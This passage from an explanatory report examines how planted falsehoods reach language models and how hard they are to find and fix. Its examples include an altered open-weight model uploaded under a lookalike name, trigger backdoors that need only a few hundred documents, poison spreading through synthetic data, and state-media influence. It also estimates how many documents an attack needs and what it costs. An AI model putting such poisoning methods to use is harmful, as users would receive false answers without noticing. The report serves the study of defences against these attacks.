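| Altered copy of an open-weight model | People who use that copy or train on its output | They have to choose it over the original |
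| Web text gathered for pretraining | Users of any model trained on that text | Developers have to collect and keep it, and the model has to see it often enough |
| Synthetic data | Users of later models | Developers have to ask the corrupted model about the subject |
| Retrieval | People whose question brings up the page | The search has to find the page while it is still online |

### An altered copy of an open model

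In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated the most direct route, editing the model itself. They worked for Mithril Security, which wanted to draw attention to how little users know about the origins of the models they download. They took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and changed one fact in it, much as Chen and colleagues did in later experiments. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the altered model behaved normally most of the time, but when asked who first landed on the moon, it answered Yuri Gagarin.

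Huynh and Hardouin then uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from the real group's name. Standard benchmarks didn't reveal the change, which is unsurprising because one wrong answer in a test of 1,000 questions lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point.

The demonstration showed that someone could upload a corrupted model to a public site, but gave no evidence that anyone had relied on the model. A warning on the page told visitors that it didn't belong to the real group and that the model was for research. In the report archived by the AI Incident Database, Huynh called the demonstration "mostly an educational example with little impact", partly because the underlying model wasn't very powerful.

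A Hugging Face spokesperson agreed that models need closer scrutiny and suggested safer file formats, according to Tech Newsday's *Mithril Security employs AI model to spread misinformation*. These formats, now common, stop a downloaded file from running hidden code, but they don't check whether the model answers "Armstrong" or "Gagarin", so they wouldn't have stopped PoisonGPT. Huynh and Hardouin wanted a way to trace where a model came from, similar to the lists of components that some software companies keep. That would expose an impostor, but it wouldn't help if the named publisher had corrupted the model. No model-sharing site seems to check uploads for false facts, and such a check would catch a wrong birth year for Halloran only if someone thought to include him.

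Altering one copy of a model leaves the original and every other copy unchanged, and a new copy starts with no downloads. The harm is limited to people who use the altered copy or products built on it, unless somebody trains another model on its output.

### How many false documents it takes

Web text could reach far more models, but a single biography is a tiny part of their training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of that text, which would have made large models safer because their training sets are larger.

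Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The effect of 250 documents was about the same in the largest models as in the smallest, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text.

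Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false fact, many times the 250 that were enough to implant a trigger that produces gibberish. The trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, so nothing contradicts what the poisoned documents teach about it, and the model needs to learn only one crude response. A false birth year, by contrast, has to compete with the true one, and the model has to give it when people ask ordinary questions in their own words.

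Halloran may resemble the trigger phrase more than most people do, because so little text gives his birth year. The near-constant number might therefore apply better to obscure facts than to famous ones, but the experiment tested neither.

It also used far less text than current training does. Its largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, whereas the small open models that Brunello describes were trained on roughly 8 to 58 times as many. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the planted behavior would survive the training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot. In a separate experiment, in which a trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

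### Whether later training removes it

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data last through later training. They pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then applied fine-tuning and preference tuning. Three of the four attacks, including one that used false facts, still had a measurable effect afterward. The later training overwrote the fourth, which tried to make models comply with harmful requests.

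The attack on facts needed no trigger. Zhang and colleagues wrote 50 false comparisons, such as Mont Blanc being taller than Mount Everest, and 50 product comparisons that always favored one brand. They prepared 50 questions for each comparison, trained on 40 and kept 10 for testing. The finished chatbots consistently favored the planted answers on the test questions. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one 7-billion-parameter model answered that Texas is slightly smaller and gave a made-up area for each state.

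The main test was easy. It compared two prepared sentences and counted a success if the model gave the planted one a higher probability. In the user-ratings experiment, success on a similar test rarely carried over to open answers. The poisoned models were also weak, having trained on only about 5 percent of the text a full version would have used.

The amount of false text is more informative. A budget of 0.1 percent came to 100 million tokens. If the 100 comparisons shared it evenly, each got about a million tokens, the low end of the 1 to 5 million per fact that Slocum and colleagues needed. The two teams used very different methods, so the agreement may be partly luck, but both figures suggest that planting a false fact about a familiar subject takes far more text than one person could casually post.

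The amount of text needed to poison a large model depends on whether the number or the share of poisoned documents matters. If the share matters, poisoning 0.1 percent of a 15-trillion-token training set would take 15 billion tokens, more than twice the length of Wikipedia. If the number matters, a million tokens might still be enough for one comparison. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number matters, but only for behavior tied to a trigger. Zhang and colleagues found that poisoning 0.001 percent of the text could have a lasting effect, but only in making models produce gibberish.

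Developers' filters are another obstacle, but probably a weak one against false facts. Zhang and colleagues expect a filter for strange text to catch some gibberish, but most filters to miss a false comparison written in normal English. They didn't run such filters on their own data. Developers also often delete repeated text before training, which might help more, because forty short questions and answers must be repeated hundreds of times to fill a million tokens.

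### When clean text strengthens the poison

Ordinary text diluted a planted falsehood in Peng and colleagues' experiment. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) describe cases where the poison worked only after they added clean examples.

The researchers first told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered Michael in German 72 percent of the time and everyone else in English. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists alone had no such effect.

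Clarke and colleagues think that the clean examples provide a contrast. In the poisoned set, the name and the task always appear together, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links the German to the task. The clean lists show the same task without any trace of German, which leaves the name as the likely cause. A simple formula expresses the idea:

share of the trait learned = 1 ÷ (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n)).

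Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean examples to 1 for closely matching ones. The constants a and c measure how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, the formula predicts that 5,000 poisoned examples alone pass on about 3 percent of the trait, and that adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises this to 76 percent. These figures are close to the measured 0 and 72 percent, but the researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the match isn't independent evidence.

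As the formula also predicts, unrelated clean data didn't help in the German experiment. The German disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers, and also when they removed the name from every example.

The effect isn't limited to hidden traits. Six hundred outdated bird names, again tied to Michael, gave Qwen3-8B a nineteenth-century manner in about 8 percent of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised this to 72 percent. (The judge of these answers was another language model, which the researchers found to be lenient.)

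None of these tests involved false facts, and all the language experiments fine-tuned small models, so the effect may not occur in pretraining. If it does apply to facts, Halloran's name could take the place of Michael's. Thousands of true biographies of other surveyors would give the model a contrast, and it might associate the false year with Halloran alone. That would help someone plant one lie but hinder someone trying to make the model unreliable about surveyors in general.

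### From one model's output to the next

Developers now use synthetic data at almost every stage of training. Typically, a developer asks an existing model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. If the existing model is corrupted, the new one could learn its errors and repeat them to people who have never heard of the corrupted model.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested how much planted content gets through. In one task they trained Llama 3 8B to give the mathematical constant e as 3.1415926, which is the value of pi, instead of 2.71828. Depending on the form of the poisoned examples, the model gave the false value in 84 or 100 percent of direct tests. They then had it answer ordinary questions like those a developer might use to produce training data. The false value turned up in only 1.1 or 0.2 percent of the answers. (The paper's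 text gives a rate below 0.1 percent, which is lower than some of its own tabulated results.)

The planted content rarely spread because few questions were about the poisoned subjects. In the question sets the researchers examined, at most 0.24 percent of questions concerned a poisoned subject, even though one of those subjects was Donald Trump. The sets presumably contain no questions about Halloran. Liang and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't solve this problem by adding more poison, because the attacker doesn't choose the next developer's questions.

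They then designed a version that does spread. It places the false statement inside answers to unrelated questions, so that the model learns to bring it up unprompted. In the most contagious form they tested, 62 percent of the model's answers contained the false value of e. The paper reports that models trained on such output showed the planted behavior about as often as the original poisoned model.

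A developer who read even ten of those answers would probably notice the error. The attack spreads by making the error conspicuous, but a false birth year is useful to an attacker mainly because nobody notices it. Synthetic data therefore looks like a poor way to corrupt one obscure fact, unless a developer deliberately generates text about minor historical figures.

A general habit, such as the tendency to guess that Kang and colleagues studied, might spread between models more easily. It could affect a corrupted model's answers to many hard questions, and a new model trained on those answers might copy it without seeing Halloran's name. The German experiment shows that a trait can pass through text with no visible sign of it, but earlier research found that this hidden transfer requires both models to start from the same parameters. Copies of one popular open-weight model would meet that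 condition. Nobody seems to have tested whether a habit of inventing facts spreads in either way.

### State media in training data

The best evidence that real-world text has shifted what models learn comes from a study of government-controlled news. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. They then searched for similar wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24 percent matched.

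Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked all of those sites would still collect most of this text.

The team tested whether commercial models had learned from such text by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly. This is evidence that they were trained on the text rather than retrieving it, because a model that can complete a phrase from its opening words has probably memorized it.

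In another experiment, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B on scripted news, then gave it ordinary English-language fine-tuning. After 6,400 articles, almost 80 percent of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Training on general Chinese web text also made the answers more favorable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democracy.

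The evidence that this text changed commercial models' answers is indirect. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favorable to China's government 75 percent of the time. Across 37 countries where one language dominates, models' answers in the local language also tended to be more favorable to the governments of countries with less press freedom. Other differences between languages could explain part of this. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* acknowledges that none of its studies could prove the claim alone, and rests its case on all of them together.

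The study measured how favorable the models' answers were, not whether they contained false facts. Waight and colleagues believe the influence on AI models has so far been unintentional, since the articles were meant for human readers. So this isn't a poisoning attack, but it shows what one would need. They expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text on a subject, repeats the same phrasing, and writes in a language that is otherwise scarce in the training data. A false claim about Halloran would need much less text to dominate its subject, but its phrasing would have to be just as consistent.

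### The Pravda network and online campaigns

Other campaigns do seem to target AI systems. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed Portal Kombat (often called the Pravda network), a group of more than 190 websites spreading pro-Russian propaganda across Europe in several languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites this network as one reason for filtering Russian propaganda out of a new model's training text. The model's developers also filter Russian text by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissent on some subjects. The remaining online text on those subjects may lean toward the official view even if nobody planted it.

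Filtering of this kind shows that developers take the risk seriously, but it isn't evidence that the network has changed a model. Claims about the network's purpose aren't evidence of that either. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, who writes that state-backed outlets imitating legitimate media often have "the primary purpose of infecting the AI models with false claims". Even if she is right, a chatbot that repeats one of those claims may have found it in a web search rather than learned it in training.

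Turning off a model's search function would help show whether it repeats a claim from the Pravda network because of training or retrieval. If the claim persisted, researchers could compare models trained before and after the network's articles appeared. No published test of this kind seems to have shown that the network caused a lasting change in a model. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million state media articles, could help with such work. It treats influence through training and through retrieval as open questions.

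There is even less evidence about the online groups that post falsehoods for AI systems to absorb. TechRadar described the aims of the Poison AI movement, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on a model. If its members each invent different falsehoods, they are unlikely to teach a model any particular one. A chatbot that searches the web could still repeat a single post on the day it appears.

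No one in these cases is known to have deliberately fed a model's own hallucinations back into training. Huynh and Hardouin chose the Gagarin error themselves, and the Chinese state scripted or selected the articles that Waight and colleagues traced. The closest case is the blogger's theory that the owners of The Editorial, an AI-written news site, meant to poison models. Even proof of that would not show whether any model had learned from the site's stories.

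## Why might obscure facts be harder to repair than sensitive subjects?

A developer would have more trouble discovering that a model gives Halloran's birth year as 1852 than correcting that answer, which isn't especially hard. Developers have good methods for subjects they can name in advance, such as dangerous biology, but most of these methods don't work on scattered facts that nobody has listed. The correction itself might also be harder to make, or harder to get to every copy of the model, though the evidence for both of these claims is weaker.

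### Faults that a developer can name

A developer can write a policy on a sensitive subject, train the model on examples that follow it, screen questions and answers, and test the result with questions about that subject. The model doesn't have to answer correctly, because a refusal is acceptable.

*Deep Ignorance* describes an unusually thorough patch of this kind. Besides trying to plant misinformation, the researchers tried removing text about biological threats before training. A language model listed telltale terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, and a program flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. More than 90 percent of the training documents passed this check. In one version, a small classifier, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, then rechecked some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing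 power used for training. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on a standard test of knowledge about biological threats, but about as well on general tests. The researchers preferred to remove too much text rather than too little, which does a model little harm when the subject is narrow.

This approach doesn't work for Halloran. The list works because texts on dangerous biology share a vocabulary, but nothing in the wording of "born in 1852" or "born in 1841" shows which is false. If the list included Halloran's name, the filter would delete the page with the right year along with the false biography. A model that refused all obscure questions wouldn't give the false year, but it also couldn't do much of what people use a model for. The smallest Llama model that Bang and colleagues tested came close to this, refusing most questions about real subjects.

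Users are also less likely to report errors about obscure facts. Suppose one in 10,000 people who receive a wrong answer notices and reports it. If a million people a month ask about a subject, the developer gets 100 reports a month. If two people a year ask about Halloran, the developer can expect one report every 5,000 years. The actual rate may be even lower, because most people who ask for his birth year don't already know it.

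These methods work when someone can say where the fault is likely to be, whether or not the subject is sensitive. If someone corrupted the dose of one rare drug, the subject would be sensitive, but a refusal wouldn't help a doctor who needed the dose, and a tester would have to find the error among thousands of correct doses. But a developer who suspected an attack on facts about nineteenth-century surveyors could list the surveyors and check each one.

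### How many questions a tester would need

Suppose someone has corrupted one in every 10,000 obscure facts, and a tester asks about facts chosen at random. The chance that *n* questions all miss the corrupted facts is 0.9999ⁿ. It falls to 5 percent when

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956.

The tester therefore needs about 30,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of asking about at least one corrupted fact. If SimpleQA's 4,326 questions were a random sample of obscure facts, which they aren't, the chance would be about 35 percent.

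The tester also needs the right answers. A program can supply them for facts in a public database such as Wikidata. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared successive versions of Wikidata and automatically turned the new and changed entries into about 506,000 questions with answers. If one fact in 10,000 were corrupted, a set that large would include about 50 corrupted facts. But someone who appears on only two or three web pages may not be in any database.

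Even if the test includes a corrupted fact, ordinary errors can hide it. The models that Thede and colleagues tested got about 82 percent of the questions wrong before any update, partly because some of the facts were recent. At that rate, a tester would have about 415,000 wrong answers, of which at most about 50 would be planted.

Comparing overall scores wouldn't reveal the problem either. If a model normally gets 40 percent of obscure questions wrong, its score on 30,000 random questions typically varies by about 0.28 percentage points by chance. The corrupted facts would lower it by at most 0.01 points. The test would need about 96 million questions for that drop to be twice the usual chance variation.

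An attempt to make a model unreliable across a whole area is much easier to detect. If someone has corrupted one in ten obscure facts, 29 random questions give a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. Accuracy would fall from 60 percent to about 54, and with about 270 questions that drop would be twice the variation expected by chance. A developer who regularly tests a model on obscure facts and keeps the earlier scores should be able to notice broad damage, but the test wouldn't show which of the untested facts were wrong.

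A developer can correct an error without knowing whether it was planted, but there may be a great many errors to correct. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked three small open-weight models against Wikidata and collected between 12,619 and 14,366 wrong answers from each.

### Correcting a single fact

Knowledge editing looked like an almost perfect way to correct errors in early tests, but Huang and colleagues point out that the standard tests didn't check whether the model was wrong before editing. On three of these tests, Llama 2 7B already answered between 37 and 61 percent of the questions correctly. When they used only questions that the models had got wrong, one fine-tuning method that had scored close to 100 percent on the older tests corrected only about 60 percent of the errors in two of the three models.

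In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) edited Llama 2 7B one fact at a time, using questions it had previously answered incorrectly. Six methods corrected an average of 38.5 percent of the errors, while earlier tests had suggested roughly 96 percent. The best method corrected 61 percent.

The older tests gave the model parts of the right answer as it wrote, and cut off its output at the length of that answer. Without this help, the edited models often kept writing after giving the answer. One correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then kept repeating his name. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, began with the expected "April 1st" but then said that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

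These results don't show whether obscure facts are harder to correct than famous ones. In Yi and colleagues' comparison, edited models could repeat rare and common medical facts almost equally well, but they answered separate test questions less accurately when the facts were rare. Yi and colleagues attribute that gap mainly to questions with several right answers, and a birth year has only one. The most effective method also changed about 16 percent of answers to unrelated questions, whether the edited fact was rare or common.

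Obscure facts may be easier to repair in one respect. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that methods that edit parameters scored below 50 percent on average on tests of whether related facts changed too, but did better on obscure subjects. The survey suggests this is because a model has stronger prior knowledge of famous subjects, which makes it harder to bring related facts into line with an edit. A model has little other knowledge of Halloran that could conflict with the right year.

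### Using the corrected fact

Repeating a corrected fact is easier than using it. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names a country's new prime minister but can't infer which party the prime minister leads. Similarly, a repaired model might say that Halloran was born in 1841 but still calculate his age in 1870 from the old false year and get 18.

A language model processes a question through a series of layers, and part of the explanation is which layer is edited. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, found that an edit in a late layer can come too late, because the model doesn't have the intermediate result it needs at that point. Repeating the edit in more than one layer raised accuracy on two-step questions by at least 15.5 percentage points. That was a 96 percent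 increase, so accuracy rose only from about 16 to about 32 percent. The model's writing also became less natural and its edits less precise.

Some edits may not usefully change what a model knows about a fact. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited two models to give English as the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The edited models completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but they did the same when the prompt ended in "is not". Nine editing methods failed this kind of test on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues think the edits mostly create a shortcut from the name to the new answer that bypasses the words in between. A repaired model might likewise answer 1841 to any question about Halloran that asks for a year, including the year he died.

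Training on many documents that treat a fact as true seems to work better. Slocum and colleagues compared this with AlphaEdit, a leading editing method, and found that AlphaEdit often taught the model one consequence of a fact but didn't produce a coherent set of answers. They were planting falsehoods, so it is an inference that the method would help with repairs. It would also be awkward to use on Halloran, because a model would have to write thousands of documents about a man whose whole record fills two or three web pages. Unless the documents repeated the same few facts, most of their details would be new hallucinations.

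### Correcting thousands of facts

Editing becomes less effective as corrections accumulate. Yang and colleagues found that after 1,000 successive edits, all the methods except one form of fine-tuning had corrected only 9.3 percent of the errors on average. That form of fine-tuning corrected 40.5 percent, but its scores for preserving answers to unrelated questions fell to between 0.4 and 20.4 percent, depending on the model. In a smaller test with five batches of 20 edits, later batches undid many of the corrections from the first.

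*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares editing with SCR, a simple form of retrieval that keeps the corrections as text outside the model. The table shows the results for a small reasoning model after a series of corrections.

| Method | Direct question | Reworded question | Implied fact | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
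| No correction | 3% | 3% | 4% | 16% |
| ROME (editing) | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit (editing) | 46% | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| SCR (retrieval) | 90% | 90% | 45% | 16% |

ROME, which rewrites a stored fact, ruined the model. AlphaEdit did better. In Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, it scored 69 percent on direct questions but only about 8 percent on implied facts and on unrelated questions. The score on unrelated questions may be less bad than it looks, because the unedited model in the table scored only 16 percent on them.

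Ren and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage. A model's internal activity varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, so the same change can be trivial in one direction and enormous in another. They measure its relative size as

size of the change ÷ usual variation in that direction.

If activity in some direction usually varies by 0.01 and an edit shifts it by 0.002, the ratio of shift to usual variation is 0.2. After 100 such edits that all push the same way, the ratio is 20. This is the worst case, since pushes in random directions would partly cancel and give a ratio of about 2. In the experiments, larger ratios accompanied worse performance for ROME but not consistently for AlphaEdit. A reasoning model also lost less than three points of accuracy in mathematics after ten ROME edits, but nearly all its accuracy after 100. Ren and colleagues describe their theory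 as a testable hypothesis. *KLOD* (2026) makes the related suggestion that small unintended shifts in a model's other answers may add up over many edits.

Thede and colleagues tested editing on a more realistic scale, using their questions about real changes in Wikidata. Methods that rewrite particular parameters broke the model within a few hundred edits. A method designed for long series of edits avoided this, but by 10,000 edits the model did no better than it had before editing. Most of these methods would therefore fail well before correcting the 12,619 errors that Huang and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B.

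Reported results are much better for newer methods. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports 87 percent success on direct questions after 15,000 edits to a Llama 3 model, compared with 2 percent for AlphaEdit, and almost no effect on unrelated answers. But its test may be as lenient as the ones Yang and colleagues criticized. GRACE, an older method, scored 99 percent on that test, yet Yang and colleagues found that it corrected under 4 percent of answers to questions from the same dataset when the model had to write them without help. *UltraEdit* (2025) claims stable performance for up to two million edits, but its most realistic evaluation, in which another language model judged the answers, didn't include a model with that many edits.

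Ordinary fine-tuning may be a better way to make many corrections. Thede and colleagues found that it worked well for about the first 100,000 updates and then began to erase earlier ones. When they blended the results of successive rounds of training, the model kept improving through all 506,000 updates. The blended model made fewer corrections than retrieval did, but it answered questions faster.

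### Repairs that need no list

Some remedies could correct or avoid an error that nobody has found. For example, a model that abstains whenever it is unsure would protect people who ask about Halloran, unless training had made it confident about 1852.

Retrieval doesn't depend on the model's confidence. Thede and colleagues stored their updates outside the model and had it look up the two closest matches for each question. The model answered the original questions almost perfectly and reworded ones correctly 79 percent of the time. It took at most twice as long. It did poorly on questions that combined two facts, because it found both facts only about 10 percent of the time.

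That store already contained the right answers. A model searching the web would have to find the page that gives 1841 and choose it over the false biography. But with retrieval, nobody would first have to find the one-in-10,000 error in Halloran's year.

The most complete repair is to restore a copy of the parameters from before the corruption, which removes every planted error, including those nobody has found. Restoring that copy wouldn't remove knowledge of dangerous biology, because the original model learned it in pretraining, so in this case corrupted obscure facts are easier to repair than a sensitive subject. However, the developer has to suspect that something is wrong and know which copy is clean. If the false text was in the pretraining data, no clean copy exists, and the developer would have to remove that text and train again.

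Patches for sensitive subjects aren't permanent either. According to *Deep Ignorance*, anyone with an open-weight model's parameters can remove most of its protections by fine-tuning.

### Reaching every copy

The developer of a closed model can correct it for every user by changing the version on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but can't recall the copies people have already downloaded or update the products built on them. This limit applies equally to a patch for dangerous biology and a correction to Halloran's birth year.

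Users' motives make sensitive subjects harder to repair than obscure facts. Some users want a model without its protections and will keep an old copy or remove the patch. Hardly anyone wants a model that gives the wrong year for a little-known surveyor, so most people would accept the correction if they heard about it and updating were easy.

The claim that obscure facts are harder to repair is therefore strongest when it is about finding the errors, and when someone has corrupted only a few facts among many. A modest test can reveal widespread damage, and a developer with a clean copy can undo it without identifying each error.

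## What can detect or undo the damage?

A developer can look for planted falsehoods in the training text, in users' ratings, in a downloaded model file or in the finished model's answers. Checks on the file are the most dependable, because they don't require anyone to know which facts are false. Checks on answers work best when an error changes from one answer to the next or contradicts a good database, so they would probably miss Halloran's false birth year once a model has learned it firmly.

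### A test with medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which came up in about 4.5 percent of the collection's documents. They first replaced 0.5 or 1 percent of the relevant text in one of the three fields with false articles written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered collections produced more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects. This is some evidence that planted falsehoods can do damage beyond the topics they target, although *Deep Ignorance* failed to corrupt a whole subject on purpose.

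The researchers then reduced the dose to 0.001 percent, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content increased by 4.8 percent, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. This took 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate. TechSpot reports that more than 7 percent of answers contained incorrect information at the same dose, but that figure includes errors the model would have made anyway. The increase is the better measure of the attack, and it is modest. Tangermann's headline overstates it by calling the whole model "compromised".

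For a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, trained on two trillion tokens, the team estimated that a similar attack would need 40,000 articles and cost under 100 dollars, keeping the share of false text at 0.001 percent. If the number of documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found for trigger phrases, the attack might need far fewer. Halloran's false biography would also have almost no competing text, unlike the false articles about vaccines, which are heavily discussed.

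The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. TechSpot reports that neither rewording the prompts nor further training on instructions repaired them.

Alber and colleagues had more success with checking the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats. A program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up whether the graph supports the claimed connection between them. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content. The team also reports an F1 score of 85.7 percent, which combines the share of harmful content caught (recall) with the share of alarms that were justified (precision):

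F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Solving this for precision gives about 80 percent, so roughly one alarm in five was false. A larger share would be false in everyday use if harmful answers were rarer there than in the test. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, says the check runs in near real time on consumer hardware and works with any model.

The check depends on a good database, and medicine has better ones than most subjects. A graph of historical figures would probably have no entry for Halloran. The program would then either flag both 1841 and 1852 or accept both, depending on how it handled claims missing from the graph.

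### Screening the training text

Removing bad text before training would be better than catching its effects afterward. A model writes the false biography used in the technique, so a developer might look for machine-written text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for whole collections of documents. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. Machine-written text tends to score low on variety and disagreement. The tool then calculates how far the collection is from a sample of text written before generative AI was widespread, allowing for how much such text normally varies.

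In one test, the tool scored 12 human and 12 machine-written documents for each of four small text generators. It ranked a random machine-written document above a random human one 81 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the generator, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Two runs of the same test often differed by 5 to 15 points, so the differences between generators may be noise. In a separate test on clean text, the tool was set to allow 5 percent false alarms and produced 4.4 to 6.7 percent. But most of that "human" text came from templates, so real legal or medical writing could give different results.

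The three-model step is slow, taking the equivalent of about five to ten months per billion tokens on one processor core. At that rate, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would take 6,000 to 12,000 years of processor time. The researchers call their measurement an upper bound because they processed one document at a time without a graphics chip. Using the step only on borderline batches cut the computation by about 62 percent.

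Even a fast and accurate version would have trouble with Halloran. The tool judges batches of documents because a single short text carries too little signal, and one false biography would hardly change a batch. It also detects machine writing rather than falsehood, so it would flag an accurate biography written by a model and pass a false one written by a person. Myakala and colleagues assume that nobody is trying to deceive the tool, and they warn that it is "not a security control".

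They also tried to show that removing suspicious text helps a model learn facts. They mixed eight invented facts with a large amount of machine-written or repetitive text and fine-tuned a small model on the result. Without screening, the model recalled seven or eight facts, so there was no damage to repair. When they removed the most suspicious 75 percent of the batches, recall fell to five or six because the screening had begun to delete the facts. The experiment is tiny, but it illustrates a serious danger for long-tail facts, since a filter could delete the only page that gives Halloran's birth year.

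Screening for poor or unusual writing works only when the planted text is poor or unusual, and a short biography with one wrong year would look ordinary. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), a standard quality classifier marked all of the planted text as low quality, but the researchers hadn't tried to make it look natural. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) used poisoned examples that read like ordinary questions and answers. It tested three anomaly detectors, each on the questions, the answers and both together, and also had a language model judge the quality of each example. Most of these configurations found no poisoned examples.

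### Limiting what one user's ratings can do

Hillel and colleagues showed that developers who train on user feedback can't rely on honest users to outvote a dishonest one. They called for better cleaning of feedback data but didn't test any defenses. According to *SAFER* (2025), most studies of poisoned ratings demonstrate the weakness, and few explore how to detect or correct it.

The simplest defense is to cap the number of ratings that count from each user. With a cap of five, someone who needs 100 ratings must control at least 20 accounts. The cap takes the developer little effort, but it mainly makes the attack more work, so the next step is to look for accounts that act together.

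X's Community Notes, in which users rate short corrections attached to posts, faces a similar problem. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) examines how groups of accounts could manipulate it, and discusses a safeguard that looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes the same way. This pattern becomes clearer each time the group acts, so the safeguard would help against someone who keeps using the same accounts to make a model unreliable about thousands of surveyors. It would help less against someone who wants to change only Halloran's birth year and can abandon the accounts afterward.

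Another approach, proposed in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026), gives more weight to raters with a good record. The paper acknowledges that someone could exploit this by rating honestly for a while to build a reputation, then using it to rate a few targets dishonestly. A coordinated group could also shift the consensus used to judge everyone's reputation. On an obscure subject, the group might be the only raters. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a way of combining ratings that is meant to reduce raters' incentive to misreport their preferences to steer the model.

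A fact's obscurity could also help the developer. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends watching for surges of praise for niche claims. A hundred approving ratings about a little-known surveyor would stand out far more than a hundred about Nvidia. The recommendation comes from a theoretical analysis, so its error rate hasn't been measured. A class researching local history could trigger a false alarm.

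Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to find the dishonest ratings. Their defense is for preference tuning that uses pairs of answers, and it assumes that an attacker has reversed which answer is preferred in up to *K* pairs. In a simplified type of model, the effect of reversing a pair can be calculated before training:

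impact = β × size of the difference between the two answers.

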